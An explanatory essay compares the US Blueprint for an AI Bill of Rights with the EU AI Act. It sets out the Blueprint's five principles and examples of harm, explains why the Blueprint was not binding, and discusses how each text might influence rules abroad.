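# The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its influence abroad compared with the EU AI Act

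## What are the two documents, and how can one country's AI rules influence another's?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a non-binding white paper about protecting the American public from harmful automated systems, meaning computing systems that make decisions about people or help others make them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published it on 4 October 2022. It contains five principles: systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, should respect data privacy, should come with notice and an explanation, and should leave people a human alternative. OSTP was concerned with everyday harms, such as those from biased software in hiring, credit and patient care.

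The AI Act is a European Union law. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, drafted it, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended and passed it. Parliament held its final vote on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act has 113 articles and thirteen annexes (Almada, 2025, *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*). It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, and backs both with fines. These rules take effect in stages, and the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed some of them.

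The main dates run as follows.

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 8 October 2021: OSTP's director, Eric Lander, and deputy director, Alondra Nelson, call for a "bill of rights" for AI in the magazine Wired.
- 4 October 2022: OSTP publishes the Blueprint.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: the White House takes the Blueprint off its website on the day Donald Trump returns to office.

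Judging by dates alone, ideas could have passed between the two texts in either direction. *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021) appeared six months after the Commission published its draft of the AI Act, and EU legislators were still debating that draft when the Blueprint came out.

*On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025) reported the Blueprint's removal together with the repeal of President Biden's main order on AI. The repeal ended the order's legal effect, but the Blueprint never had any. *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, from the business research group The Conference Board, judged the Blueprint "likely no longer operative", which can only have meant that officials would stop consulting it. The text survives in the National Archives' copy of the Biden White House site.

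### White papers, regulations and soft law

A white paper is a government report that describes a problem and recommends what to do about it. Some lead to legislation and others don't. The EU also used one. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (2025) traces the AI Act back to a Commission white paper of February 2020, which the formal proposal followed fourteen months later. The Commission can propose EU laws, so it could follow its white paper with a legislative proposal, but OSTP could only advise. Lander and Nelson acknowledged this in 2021, when they called listing the rights "just a first step". They mentioned possible next steps, including new laws, a federal refusal to buy software that failed to respect the rights, and matching conditions for federal contractors.

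The AI Act is a regulation, which under the EU's treaties is binding in its entirety and applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. A software firm in Lisbon therefore faces the same Act as one in Helsinki. A directive, the EU's other main type of law, sets a goal that each country then writes into its own statutes.

Soft law is the legal term for principles, standards and guidance that shape conduct but that no court or agency can enforce. Most governments started with soft law on AI. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observes that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

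Soft law can still matter, but only if someone chooses to use it. A purchasing office can write a principle into its contracts, which a court can then enforce, and a legislator can copy a definition into a bill. Members of the public can also hold institutions to the principles. At the Blueprint's launch, the White House OSTP suggested that parents could use them as a set of questions for school administrators, and that workers could cite them when arguing for better conditions.

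### What influence means here

People have made large claims for both documents that are hard to check as stated. The January 2025 post on Trump's order credits the Blueprint with "a profound influence" on state and local rules. When the Council of the EU approved the AI Act, it announced that the Act "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) quotes this line as typical self-congratulation.

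A document can be said to have influenced a legislature, agency, company or international body if that body has done something it would not otherwise have done, or has done it differently, and some evidence connects the change to the document. Praise at a summit doesn't qualify, because nothing has changed, and neither does a similar foreign law unless there is evidence connecting it to the document.

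### The Brussels effect

Most research on how EU rules spread to other countries starts from an idea that the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The theory covers both what companies do (the de facto Brussels effect) and what other governments enact (the de jure effect).

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, explains how companies spread EU rules abroad. The EU sets a strict standard for anyone who sells in its market. That market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave it, so they comply. If running two versions of a product costs more than running one, a company applies the EU standard worldwide, including in countries whose governments never agreed to it.

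According to Bradford, this happens only when five conditions are met. The regulating power needs a large consumer market, the institutions to enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. It must also regulate something that cannot move elsewhere. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but capital can leave for a friendlier jurisdiction, so rules about consumer products spread abroad more easily than rules about finance. The fifth condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is that companies find it impractical or unattractive to split their production by region. The obstacle may be legal (a global merger cannot go through in one country and not another), technical, or a matter of cost. Bradford relies on this condition most, because it explains why firms follow some EU rules everywhere and others only in Europe.

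The de jure effect often grows out of the de facto one. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* points out that a multinational that has rebuilt its processes around an EU rule has good reason to oppose a different rule at home. It may lobby for a matching one. Governments also copy EU laws for convenience, since the laws are detailed and exist in many languages. Bradford notes that a country with few specialist officials can save a good deal of work by using one as a template.

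The Blueprint could not trigger the part of this process that works through companies, because firms could ignore it without risking their access to the American market. They therefore had no compliance costs to spread across their other markets. A company might still have adopted the principles for its reputation, but without the pressure that Bradford's theory relies on.

### Greenleaf's four channels

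People now use the phrase "Brussels effect" for almost any trace of EU law abroad. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf criticizes this loose usage in *EU AI Act* and distinguishes four channels of influence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since 2018, illustrates them well because nearly everyone who predicts the AI Act's future has this precedent in mind.

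One channel is direct extraterritorial application, where the law binds people outside the EU. The GDPR imposes duties and possible penalties on foreign companies for conduct that has effects inside the Union. The AI Act has similar provisions. Almada points to one that covers systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the company behind them is based.

Bradford calls voluntary adoption by companies the de facto effect. Crum names Apple and Google as firms that extended GDPR standards to their global business, and Brookings cites the many websites that ask every visitor for consent to cookies, a practice that comes from the GDPR and an older EU directive on electronic privacy. An American company that grants GDPR rights to its users in France is complying with the law, which falls under the previous channel. Adoption is voluntary when the company also grants those rights to users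 in Ohio.

Legislators can also imitate the law. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Kenya explicitly followed the GDPR in 2019 and that Sri Lanka modeled its 2022 data protection act directly on it. Countries have an incentive to do this because the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to its own, a status known as adequacy. South Korea obtained that status after amending its law in 2020. Such imitation reflects the EU's bargaining power as well as the merits of the text.

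Greenleaf's last channel is international agreements and technical standards. If the EU gets its approach into a treaty, or into a standard from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), countries that implement it adopt EU policy indirectly. This channel is the hardest of the four to trace because those countries' legislators may never have read the EU law.

The Blueprint could not apply directly in other countries, and companies faced no market pressure to adopt it. It could realistically spread abroad only if legislators imitated it or international texts included its ideas.

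### What counts as evidence of borrowing

The best evidence that one country's rules influenced another's is an explicit acknowledgment of the source. Kosovo's 2019 data protection law states that the country will comply with the GDPR, and according to CEPA, the law that Albania's parliament passed in December 2024 contains a similar statement of alignment. In Brazil, participants in the debate around the data protection bill cited the GDPR as a model. Even a clear acknowledgment doesn't show how much was adopted, since Brazil's law differs from the GDPR on fines, the legal grounds for processing data and how firms report breaches.

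Copied wording is nearly as strong evidence of influence. The United Kingdom is the extreme case, since it kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU. More often, two texts share an unusual definition, or a list in the same order, that their drafters are unlikely to have come up with independently.

A shared structure is weaker evidence of influence. CEPA finds many structural similarities between the GDPR and Indonesia's 2022 data protection law, including data protection officers and individual rights to access, correct and erase data. The more such features two laws share, and the more unusual those features are, the less likely the match is a coincidence. A law's text may also overstate what a country has put into practice. By mid-2025, Indonesia had still not set up the supervisory authority that its law calls for.

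Similarity between two countries' laws is weak evidence that one influenced the other, as the history of privacy law shows. Argentina's law has required informed consent and limited the purposes of data processing since 2000, well before the GDPR existed. Turkey's 2016 law drew on the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counts that many countries with such laws by March 2025. The list begins with Sweden in 1973, decades before the GDPR, so the GDPR can't explain all of these laws.

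Amendments are more informative because a revised law can be compared with its earlier version. Greenleaf (2025) concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing privacy laws now matter more than new laws in countries that had none. Japan has had a data protection act since 2003 and added rules on breach notification and pseudonymized data in 2020. Comparing the two versions shows what changed after the GDPR, but timing alone doesn't show that the GDPR was the reason.

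The risk of a false match is even greater with AI, because the Blueprint and the AI Act share an earlier source. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centered values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. All 36 OECD members at the time, including the United States, and six other countries adopted them, according to *The U.S. Announces Endorsement of OECD's Principles for Responsible AI* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The United States and most EU governments had therefore endorsed fairness, transparency and safety in AI before either side drafted its own document.

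A national strategy that promises those same things could have drawn on the OECD, the Blueprint, the AI Act or none of them. Some of the more specific ideas also have older sources. The GDPR already gave people a right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a decision with serious consequences for them, so a later bill with a right to human review did not necessarily take it from the Blueprint's fifth principle. Almada notes that the EU itself borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system for the AI Act, so a third country using that definition may have taken it from either source.

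Crum draws on "experimentalist governance", an idea from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which regulators facing an uncertain problem watch one another and copy selectively, with no single rule-setter at the center. If this describes AI regulation, such mixed influences are normal and many laws will draw on several sources. The useful question about each law is then where each provision came from.

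The telling signs of the AI Act's influence are its more unusual features, such as the split between providers and deployers or its specific list of high-risk uses. For the Blueprint, they are a citation by name, its five headings taken together, or its own wording on algorithmic discrimination. The absence of these signs does not rule out influence. Almada expects some legislators to deliberately avoid following the EU's lead, and a government that wants its law to look homegrown has good reason to leave out its sources.

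## What did the Blueprint say people were entitled to?

OSTP set out the five principles in three pages, addressing the reader as "you". Each begins with a protection the reader should have, such as "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems", and then says what the people who build and use such systems ought to do. The White House's launch-day fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), describes the principles as protections to which everyone in America "should be entitled". *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy*, a chapter of the Blueprint, notes that the Constitution and civil rights law already required some of these protections and that others would need new laws.

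### Which systems the principles covered

OSTP chose not to define artificial intelligence, explaining that definitions of AI change as fast as the technology does and that less sophisticated tools can cause the same harms. A simple scoring formula that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits hurts that person as much as a neural network that makes the same mistake.

The principles in the White House OSTP's Blueprint apply to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

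The Blueprint defines an automated system as "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how officials carry out a policy, collect data, or "otherwise interact" with people. It excludes only passive infrastructure, such as web hosting, data storage and cybersecurity, provided that infrastructure plays no part in decisions and collects no data.

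The second part of the test has three headings, and an appendix gives examples for each.

- Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy: content moderation tools, predictive policing, and software that checks signatures on mail-in ballots.
- Equal opportunities: plagiarism detectors, tenant screening, and algorithms that decide on hiring, pay or dismissal.
- Critical resources and services: diagnostic tools, credit scoring, fraud detection in benefit programs, and controls for the electrical grid.

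Critics objected that the definition of an automated system could describe almost any software a person uses. The word "meaningfully" is therefore almost the only limit on the Blueprint's scope. OSTP defined nine terms, including "equity" and "communities", but did not define "meaningfully". Its examples suggest a low threshold, since they include wellness apps, smart home systems and virtual-reality training at work.

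OSTP wanted safeguards to be proportionate to the harm a system could do, which makes the Blueprint's broad scope less burdensome than it looks. A wellness app would need far less testing than software that informs prison sentences. Each organization would still have to judge how much harm its product could do. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but a company facing fines would want a clearer rule.

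The test also covers effects on communities, which OSTP defined broadly to include neighborhoods, Native American Tribes and online social networks. OSTP reasoned that automated systems mostly collect data on individuals, but the full harm may be visible only across a group. For example, a person stopped by the police cannot tell from that one encounter whether software keeps sending patrols to the same streets, but arrest figures for the whole neighborhood might show it.

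### The technical companion

*From Principles to Practice*, the Blueprint's technical companion, fills about 40 of the Blueprint's 73 pages. OSTP meant it as a handbook for anyone who designs, uses, oversees or makes policy on automated systems, and for the people those systems affect. It covers each principle in three parts. The first explains why the principle is important and gives examples of harm. The second, usually the most detailed, lists the practices that people should expect. The third describes laws, policies and company practices that already do something similar, such as a 2019 Idaho law that requires proof that pretrial risk-assessment tools are free of bias before anyone uses them.

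OSTP described the expected practices as a starting point for technical standards that others would write for particular sectors, and it set hardly any numerical thresholds. For example, developers should test for disparities between groups, but the companion sets no maximum acceptable disparity. They should also delete personal data "as soon as possible", but it doesn't give a number of days.

The evidence for the examples of harm varies in strength. Peer-reviewed studies support some of them, including two from healthcare, while many others rest on news reports. A few describe worries or possibilities, such as an insurer that "might" use a person's social media posts to set life insurance rates.

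### Safe and effective systems

At the launch, Nelson (2022) said in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering* that "the systems you use should work". The full principle also includes protection from harms that designers did not intend but could have foreseen.

One of OSTP's examples is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021, it performed worse than its designer claimed. Its false alarms also caused "alert fatigue", in which staff stop paying attention to warnings.

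Under the White House OSTP's recommended practices, the model would have been tested before any hospital relied on it. The tests should resemble real conditions as closely as possible, and a hospital whose patients or procedures differed materially might need new tests. The hospital would then compare the model with its existing procedures. The model would have to perform at least as well as the hospital's human staff, both at the start and for as long as it stayed in use. If it fell short, the hospital should be willing not to deploy it.

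The Blueprint said that organizations should keep monitoring a system after launch and check its predictions against real outcomes, not just ask operators whether the predictions seemed right. Researchers, journalists and auditors should also be able to examine the full system, and its owner should not be able to withdraw their access without a good reason. Such access could have exposed the problem with a proprietary product like the sepsis model before it reached hundreds of hospitals.

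The Blueprint also said that designers should consult the people a system will affect, preferably before introducing it, along with experts in the field and in civil rights. OSTP accepted that companies might need to keep these consultations confidential until a product launch.

The principle also covers the data that systems learn from. OSTP cited a policing algorithm that repeatedly sent officers to neighborhoods they regularly visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere. The arrests they made there went back into the data, which led the algorithm to send them again. To prevent such loops, the Blueprint says developers should track any data that came from an earlier algorithm and should justify using a data source by more than its past correlation with the outcome.

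### Algorithmic discrimination protections

OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of their race, sex, religion, age, disability or another characteristic the law protects. The definition also names pregnancy, gender identity, veteran status and genetic information, among others. Since it includes impacts, a system can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The word "unjustified" allows differences that have a good reason, but OSTP did not say what counts as one.

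The Blueprint uses a hiring tool to illustrate how such discrimination arises. The tool learned what a company's mostly male employees had in common, then marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The main text does not name the company, but the endnote cites a 2018 Reuters report about Amazon.

Removing applicants' sex from the data does not solve this problem, because other details, which OSTP called proxies, can still reveal it. The Blueprint said developers should look for proxies by testing how closely each attribute in the data correlates with demographic characteristics. They should remove any proxy they find, and may be able to use a different attribute instead. At the very least, they should make sure a proxy does not carry undue weight.

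The Blueprint also said organizations should test a system's results for disparities, both before launch and in use. This included comparing how well the system performs for different groups and how often each group gets a favorable result, and checking calibration, meaning whether the same score implies the same likelihood of the predicted outcome in every group. These tests require demographic data, which OSTP wanted organizations to keep separate from the data the system uses.

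Such tests uncovered a flaw in a widely used healthcare algorithm. It was supposed to identify patients who would need extra care, and it estimated their needs from the cost of their past treatment. Black patients generally had less access to care, so their treatment had cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm rated their needs as lower. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who documented the pattern in 2019, showed that developers could reduce the bias by predicting something closer to illness, such as active chronic conditions.

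When tests reveal a disparity, the organization should record it and justify any continued use of the system. OSTP suggested comparing several models and choosing the one with the least adverse impact. If none is good enough, the organization should reconsider using the system at all. It should also produce an algorithmic impact assessment, a report on the test results, any remaining disparities and the steps taken to correct them.

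OSTP wanted these efforts to go further than anti-discrimination law clearly requires. For instance, it said design-stage assessments should consider people in rural areas and people in persistent poverty.

### Data privacy

Under the privacy principle, people should have protection by default and a say in how others use data about them. The Blueprint rejected the common practice of treating a click on long terms of service as consent. Consent should count only where people can give it meaningfully. A request for consent should be short and cover a specific use, period and set of recipients. If any of these changes, the company should ask again.

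The Blueprint also said companies should practice data minimization, which means collecting only what a specific purpose strictly requires. They should set a time limit for keeping the data and reassess the risks before reusing it in a new context. People should be able to see and correct their data.

The Blueprint said people should also be able to withdraw consent, and that the company should then remove their data, even from machine learning models built with it, as far as the law permits. This is demanding because a trained model does not store each person's information separately, so the developer may have to retrain it. OSTP cited as precedents enforcement actions by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, against the photo app Everalbum and the diet company Weight Watchers.

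The rules are stricter in "sensitive domains", which include health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. In one of OSTP's examples, the breathing machines that people with sleep apnea use at night send usage data to patients' insurers, who may then refuse to cover the device. Patients did not know that anyone other than their doctor was monitoring them.

The Blueprint says organizations should use sensitive data only for functions that are necessary in that domain, unless the person agrees to more, and should never sell it through data brokers. An insurer that receives health data to arrange payment, for example, should use it only for that purpose. This rule might not have helped the sleep apnea patients, since an insurer could argue that deciding on coverage is part of arranging payment.

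The Blueprint said that nobody should use continuous monitoring in workplaces, public schools or public accommodations, such as shops and hotels. Elsewhere, it said, surveillance should be strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose, proportionate, and as uninvasive as possible. Some critics thought this wording accepted surveillance that the Blueprint should have opposed outright, including real-time monitoring of public places.

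Many of these ideas are much older than the Blueprint. OSTP acknowledged that they are related to the Fair Information Practice Principles, which come from a 1973 report by an advisory committee to a US federal department. Governments around the world have since written those principles into privacy laws.

### Notice and explanation

The Blueprint said people should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them, even if the system was only one of several factors.

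The Blueprint gave the example of an older person with disabilities who had lost home healthcare paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The client's lawyer could not work out why, and the client had no way of knowing what to challenge until a witness at a court hearing revealed that the state had recently adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

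The Blueprint said that an organization using a system should publish a plain-language description of it that is easy to find. The notice should name who designed each component and who is using the system, and people should receive it before or while the system affects them. The Blueprint also said organizations should test their notices on real readers to see whether people could find, understand and act on them.

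An explanation should come with the decision or soon afterwards. What it contains depends on who needs it, since a person preparing an appeal needs different information from an expert checking the system. It must also be valid, meaning it accurately reflects the factors behind the decision. This is difficult for complex models, because an explanation constructed afterwards can be plausible but wrong.

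The Blueprint recommended that organizations use only "fully transparent models", whose behavior can be fully explained before anyone uses them, where the consequences are serious, as in criminal justice. Critics replied that the term was unclear and that many machine learning systems could never qualify, however useful. The White House OSTP held that complexity should not be an excuse for leaving important decisions unexplained.

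Credit law partly supports that position. Federal law already requires lenders, in certain circumstances, to give reasons for refusing an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises consumer lending, had asserted earlier in 2022 that lenders using complex algorithms still had this duty. Lenders' experience shows that businesses can routinely explain individual decisions, though it does not settle whether the same approach would work for a medical or policing model.

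### Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback

The final principle says people should be able to opt out of an automated system and use a human process instead, "where appropriate". If the system has failed or they want to contest the result, they should be able to reach a person who can quickly put things right. Speakers at OSTP's public panels on equal opportunity and on social welfare had asked for human alternatives during the year of consultation before the Blueprint was published.

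In one of OSTP's examples, a patient could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She managed to track down the explanation, but notice and explanation were not enough. Doctors were afraid to override the system, so she went without pain relief.

The Blueprint says that if a human reviewer overturns an automated decision, the organization should correct it throughout the system, undo its consequences and take steps to prevent the same error. Organizations should train reviewers and operators to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment. Human review should not be much more burdensome than the automated process, and organizations should publish average and maximum waiting times for it.

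The Blueprint said the amount of human help should depend on what is at stake. Where delay does harm, as when a system withholds someone's wages, help should be available immediately. In sensitive domains, the Blueprint called for a human to consider any high-risk decision, including those about prison sentences and medical care, before it took effect.

Elections already provided a working example. Software that compares signatures on mail-in ballots is less reliable for some voters, including people who have disabilities or have changed their names. By OSTP's count, at least 24 states had laws that let voters fix a problem with their ballot so that it is counted. Election officials contact the voter, who can supply a new signature or other information.

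### Qualifiers and omissions

Each of the five principles calls on organizations to publish their reports, such as safety evaluations and impact assessments, "whenever possible." The companion lists intellectual property, law enforcement and national security as reasons for keeping them private. Reports withheld for these reasons should go to oversight bodies or to officers responsible for privacy, civil liberties or ethics. In a private company, those officers may well be its own employees. A business that did not want to publish unflattering test results could cite trade secrets and still claim to be following the principle.

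"Where appropriate" has a greater effect, because it determines whether someone can opt out at all. The Blueprint says this should depend on "reasonable expectations in a given context", with attention to accessibility and to especially harmful impacts. It does not say who should decide, so in practice the organization running the system would. Expectations also change. If every large employer screened applications by software, an applicant could hardly claim to expect a human reader, so the case for an opt-out would weaken as automation became harder to avoid.

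The Blueprint also does not fully specify who is responsible for what. It addresses most of its practices to designers, developers and deployers together, and OSTP defined none of these roles. The companion assigns some tasks, such as monitoring for discrimination after launch, to whoever deploys or uses the system. But if a hospital buys a faulty model, the principles do not settle whether the hospital or the vendor should have tested it beforehand.

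Unlike the AI Act, the Blueprint banned nothing and set no penalties. Its provisions were recommendations, though some read like prohibitions. It says nobody should develop or use systems whose purpose is to violate other people's safety, and its examples of harm include stalking tools and apps that create fake nude images. The passages on workplace monitoring and the sale of sensitive data are just as firm.

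The Blueprint also created no regulator. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), senior officials expected enforcement sector by sector. The Department of Health and Human Services might focus on AI in healthcare, for example, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated algorithmic discrimination in housing prices. Since the Blueprint gave these departments no new powers, they would have to rely on laws they already enforced. Those laws left large gaps, and OSTP itself noted that the United States had no comprehensive law on personal data.

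## Why was the Blueprint not binding?

The Blueprint had no legal force because OSTP has no general power to make rules for companies or other parts of the government. Congress could have written the principles into law, and President Biden could have ordered federal agencies to follow them. Neither had happened by October 2022, so the reasons were political as well as legal.

### The legal disclaimer

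The White House OSTP put a long disclaimer before the Blueprint's principles. *About this Document* gives the full text, whose clauses rule out several ways someone might have tried to give the Blueprint legal effect.

The Blueprint says that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy", so an agency that ignored it was not defying the administration. Two pages later, White House OSTP called it a "national values statement" that should inform policy decisions wherever existing law gives no guidance. The two passages are barely compatible. OSTP was asking officials to consult the principles without committing the government to act on them.

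The Blueprint also does not change or "direct an interpretation of" any statute, regulation, policy or international instrument. If a tenant sued a landlord under federal housing law because screening software had rejected her, her lawyer could show the judge OSTP's definition of algorithmic discrimination, but could not argue that it had broadened the legal definition of discrimination.

Neither the public nor federal agencies had to comply with the Blueprint. OSTP also warned that adopting the five principles might not satisfy existing law, so a bank could follow all of them and still violate the rules on credit.

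Under another clause, the Blueprint creates no "legal right, benefit, or defense" that anyone could enforce against the government or any other person, so a patient, for example, could not sue a hospital for breaching it. The clause also preserves sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Blueprint was optional because of its statement that nobody had to comply. This clause alone would not have made it optional, since presidents routinely put very similar wording in executive orders, which agencies must still obey.

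In the clause most relevant to readers abroad, the Blueprint states that it is "not determinative" of the US position in any international negotiation. American diplomats could therefore argue for something weaker or different, and a foreign government could not hold them to the five principles.

### The treatment of police and national security

OSTP added that the principles were not meant to stop or restrict anything a government agency may lawfully do, whether in policing, national security or intelligence. Some principles might not suit a system that an agency needed for its mission. For example, telling people about a system could reveal police sources or methods, so OSTP accepted that notice might have to be adjusted or left out.

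The disclaimer pointed to existing safeguards in place of the principles. Agencies would remain subject to the courts and to privacy and civil liberties oversight. They also had to follow President Trump's Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, required them to adhere to a set of principles when deploying AI. For defense and intelligence work, OSTP deferred to the ethics principles that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies had written for themselves. The Blueprint could inform how they applied those principles "where feasible".

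Civil liberties groups objected immediately. ReNika Moore, director of the American Civil Liberties Union's racial justice program, welcomed the Blueprint as an important step, but the ACLU statement also insisted on "no loopholes or carve-outs", because automated systems used in policing and national security can deprive people of their liberty. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, written after a panel discussion in December 2022, called the treatment of law enforcement perhaps the document's greatest limitation. It cited airport security and border officers as federal users of facial recognition who escaped scrutiny, and proposed that OSTP publish an addendum for them.

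The Blueprint covered police software, as its examples of predictive policing show, but agencies had wide discretion to decide that a principle did not fit their work. Calling this a "carve-out" therefore slightly overstates what OSTP did. The exemption removed no legal protection, because the Blueprint had not created any. It would be more likely to do harm later, if officials made the principles binding and kept the exemption.

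### What OSTP has the power to do

After President Nixon abolished the White House's science advisory structure, Congress made the function permanent by creating OSTP in the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976. Under the act, the office's director advises the president, evaluates federal science programs, helps coordinate research across agencies, and assists with research budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). Even on budgets, the final decisions belong to the president, the Cabinet and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management.

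The same analysis notes that OSTP may issue "general policy frameworks", often as white papers, to help agencies follow the president's priorities, and gives the Blueprint as its example. Publishing a non-binding framework was thus a normal use of the office's powers. OSTP was also far too small to enforce rules on software across the economy. Congress gave it just under $8 million for 2023, and it relied heavily on staff borrowed from other agencies and institutions.

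Congress can give OSTP a stronger role, as it did when it told the office to standardize what researchers seeking federal funding must disclose about conflicts of interest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), the resulting forms were to be a required part of every application for a federal research grant. OSTP had no similar mandate for software used in hiring, lending or healthcare.

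### From statute to white paper

The federal government could have adopted the five principles through several instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how easily a later government can remove them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone it covers, including companies | Congress, with a new statute; courts, if it violates the Constitution |
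| Agency rule | A federal agency, using powers Congress gave it | Companies and people the agency regulates | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; courts |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies directly, and companies mainly through contracts | The same or a later president; Congress; courts |
| OMB memorandum | The budget office | Federal agencies | OMB, or the president |
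| White paper | Any government office | Nobody | The office can withdraw it, but there is nothing to repeal |

Only a statute, or an agency rule authorized by one, could have placed general duties on private companies, as the AI Act does. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the power to make rules for lenders, but no agency had authority over automated systems in general.

An executive order would have been much quicker than legislation, because the president can sign one without a vote in Congress. The president can also use an order to change what the government buys. But the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Biden's later order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months.

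The president or OMB could have made, at least in part, the changes to federal purchasing and contracts that Lander and Nelson suggested in 2021. The new laws and regulations they suggested needed Congress or an agency with the right powers. Lander and Nelson also hoped that states might adopt similar practices. A year later, OSTP's "bill of rights" had become a "blueprint" for one. *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), a news item for human resources executives, described this as a step back from the original call.

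### The bills that stalled in Congress

At the launch, the White House OSTP said policymakers could "codify these measures into law". Congress was already considering two bills that overlapped with the Blueprint, and both were at risk of failing.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required companies to assess automated systems that make critical decisions about people, such as who gets a home or a loan, for bias and effectiveness. *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2022) reports that the bill would also have created a public register of these systems at the Federal Trade Commission and given the agency 75 more staff to enforce the law. The Blueprint recommended similar assessments but gave no agency the power to require them.

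The bill never left committee. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) records its last major action in the House as referral to a subcommittee on 4 February, the day after its introduction. All 38 House cosponsors were Democrats. The Senate version had ten sponsors, also all Democrats, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as dead after its referral to committee. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats and their independent allies then held 50 seats, so a bill without Republican support had almost no chance. An earlier version had stalled in 2019, and Democrats introduced another in 2025.

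The American Data Privacy and Protection Act had much better prospects. It would have let companies collect only the data they needed for a product or service, or for a list of permitted uses, and would have banned discrimination in the use of personal data. These provisions resemble the Blueprint's second and third principles. Members of both parties negotiated the bill, and a House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022.

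The bill failed because it would have overridden parts of state privacy laws, including California's, which the state's leaders considered stronger. On 1 September, about a month before the Blueprint came out, Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) reported that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected to the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022) called her statement "a potential death knell". Pelosi never brought the bill to a vote of the full House.

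In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026), Cameron Kerry, a privacy policy specialist at the Brookings Institution, recalls talking to influential California representatives who would have defied Pelosi if the bill had reached the floor. He also describes a coalition of 48 groups, drawn together partly by the ban on discrimination, that urged Pelosi to hold a vote. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible Senate committee, was another obstacle. She thought the bill too weak, and according to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*, it probably could not pass the Senate without her support.

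These disputes were mostly about state law and the strength of enforcement, and a White House paper on principles could not settle them. Time was also short, because Republicans won the House in the midterm elections five weeks after the Blueprint appeared. A second privacy bill failed in 2024, after its Republican sponsor removed the civil rights provision to satisfy members of her own party and lost many of the bill's other supporters.

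Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. House Republicans proposed a new one in April 2026, but an expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) called the chance of passage before the end of the year "vanishingly small". Delay has also made compromise harder because, as Kerry points out, many more states now have their own privacy laws, so more legislators have something to defend against a federal bill.

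### Why Biden did not issue an order in 2022

The deadlock in Congress explains why there was no statute, but Biden could direct federal agencies without Congress. On his first day in office, he had ordered them to address inequities, and Trump's order on the government's use of AI was still in force. In October 2022, agencies therefore had to follow Trump's AI principles but not those published by Biden's science office.

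OSTP's launch post does not explain why the Blueprint was not binding. It presents the Blueprint as an early step and calls the actions agencies announced that day "only a down payment". According to WRAL TechWire, a senior official also told reporters that the administration was exploring how to align federal grants with its AI guidance. On this account, binding measures would follow once agencies had worked out what the principles meant in their own fields. The disclaimer also refers to future guidance for particular sectors, such as school security and automated medical diagnosis.

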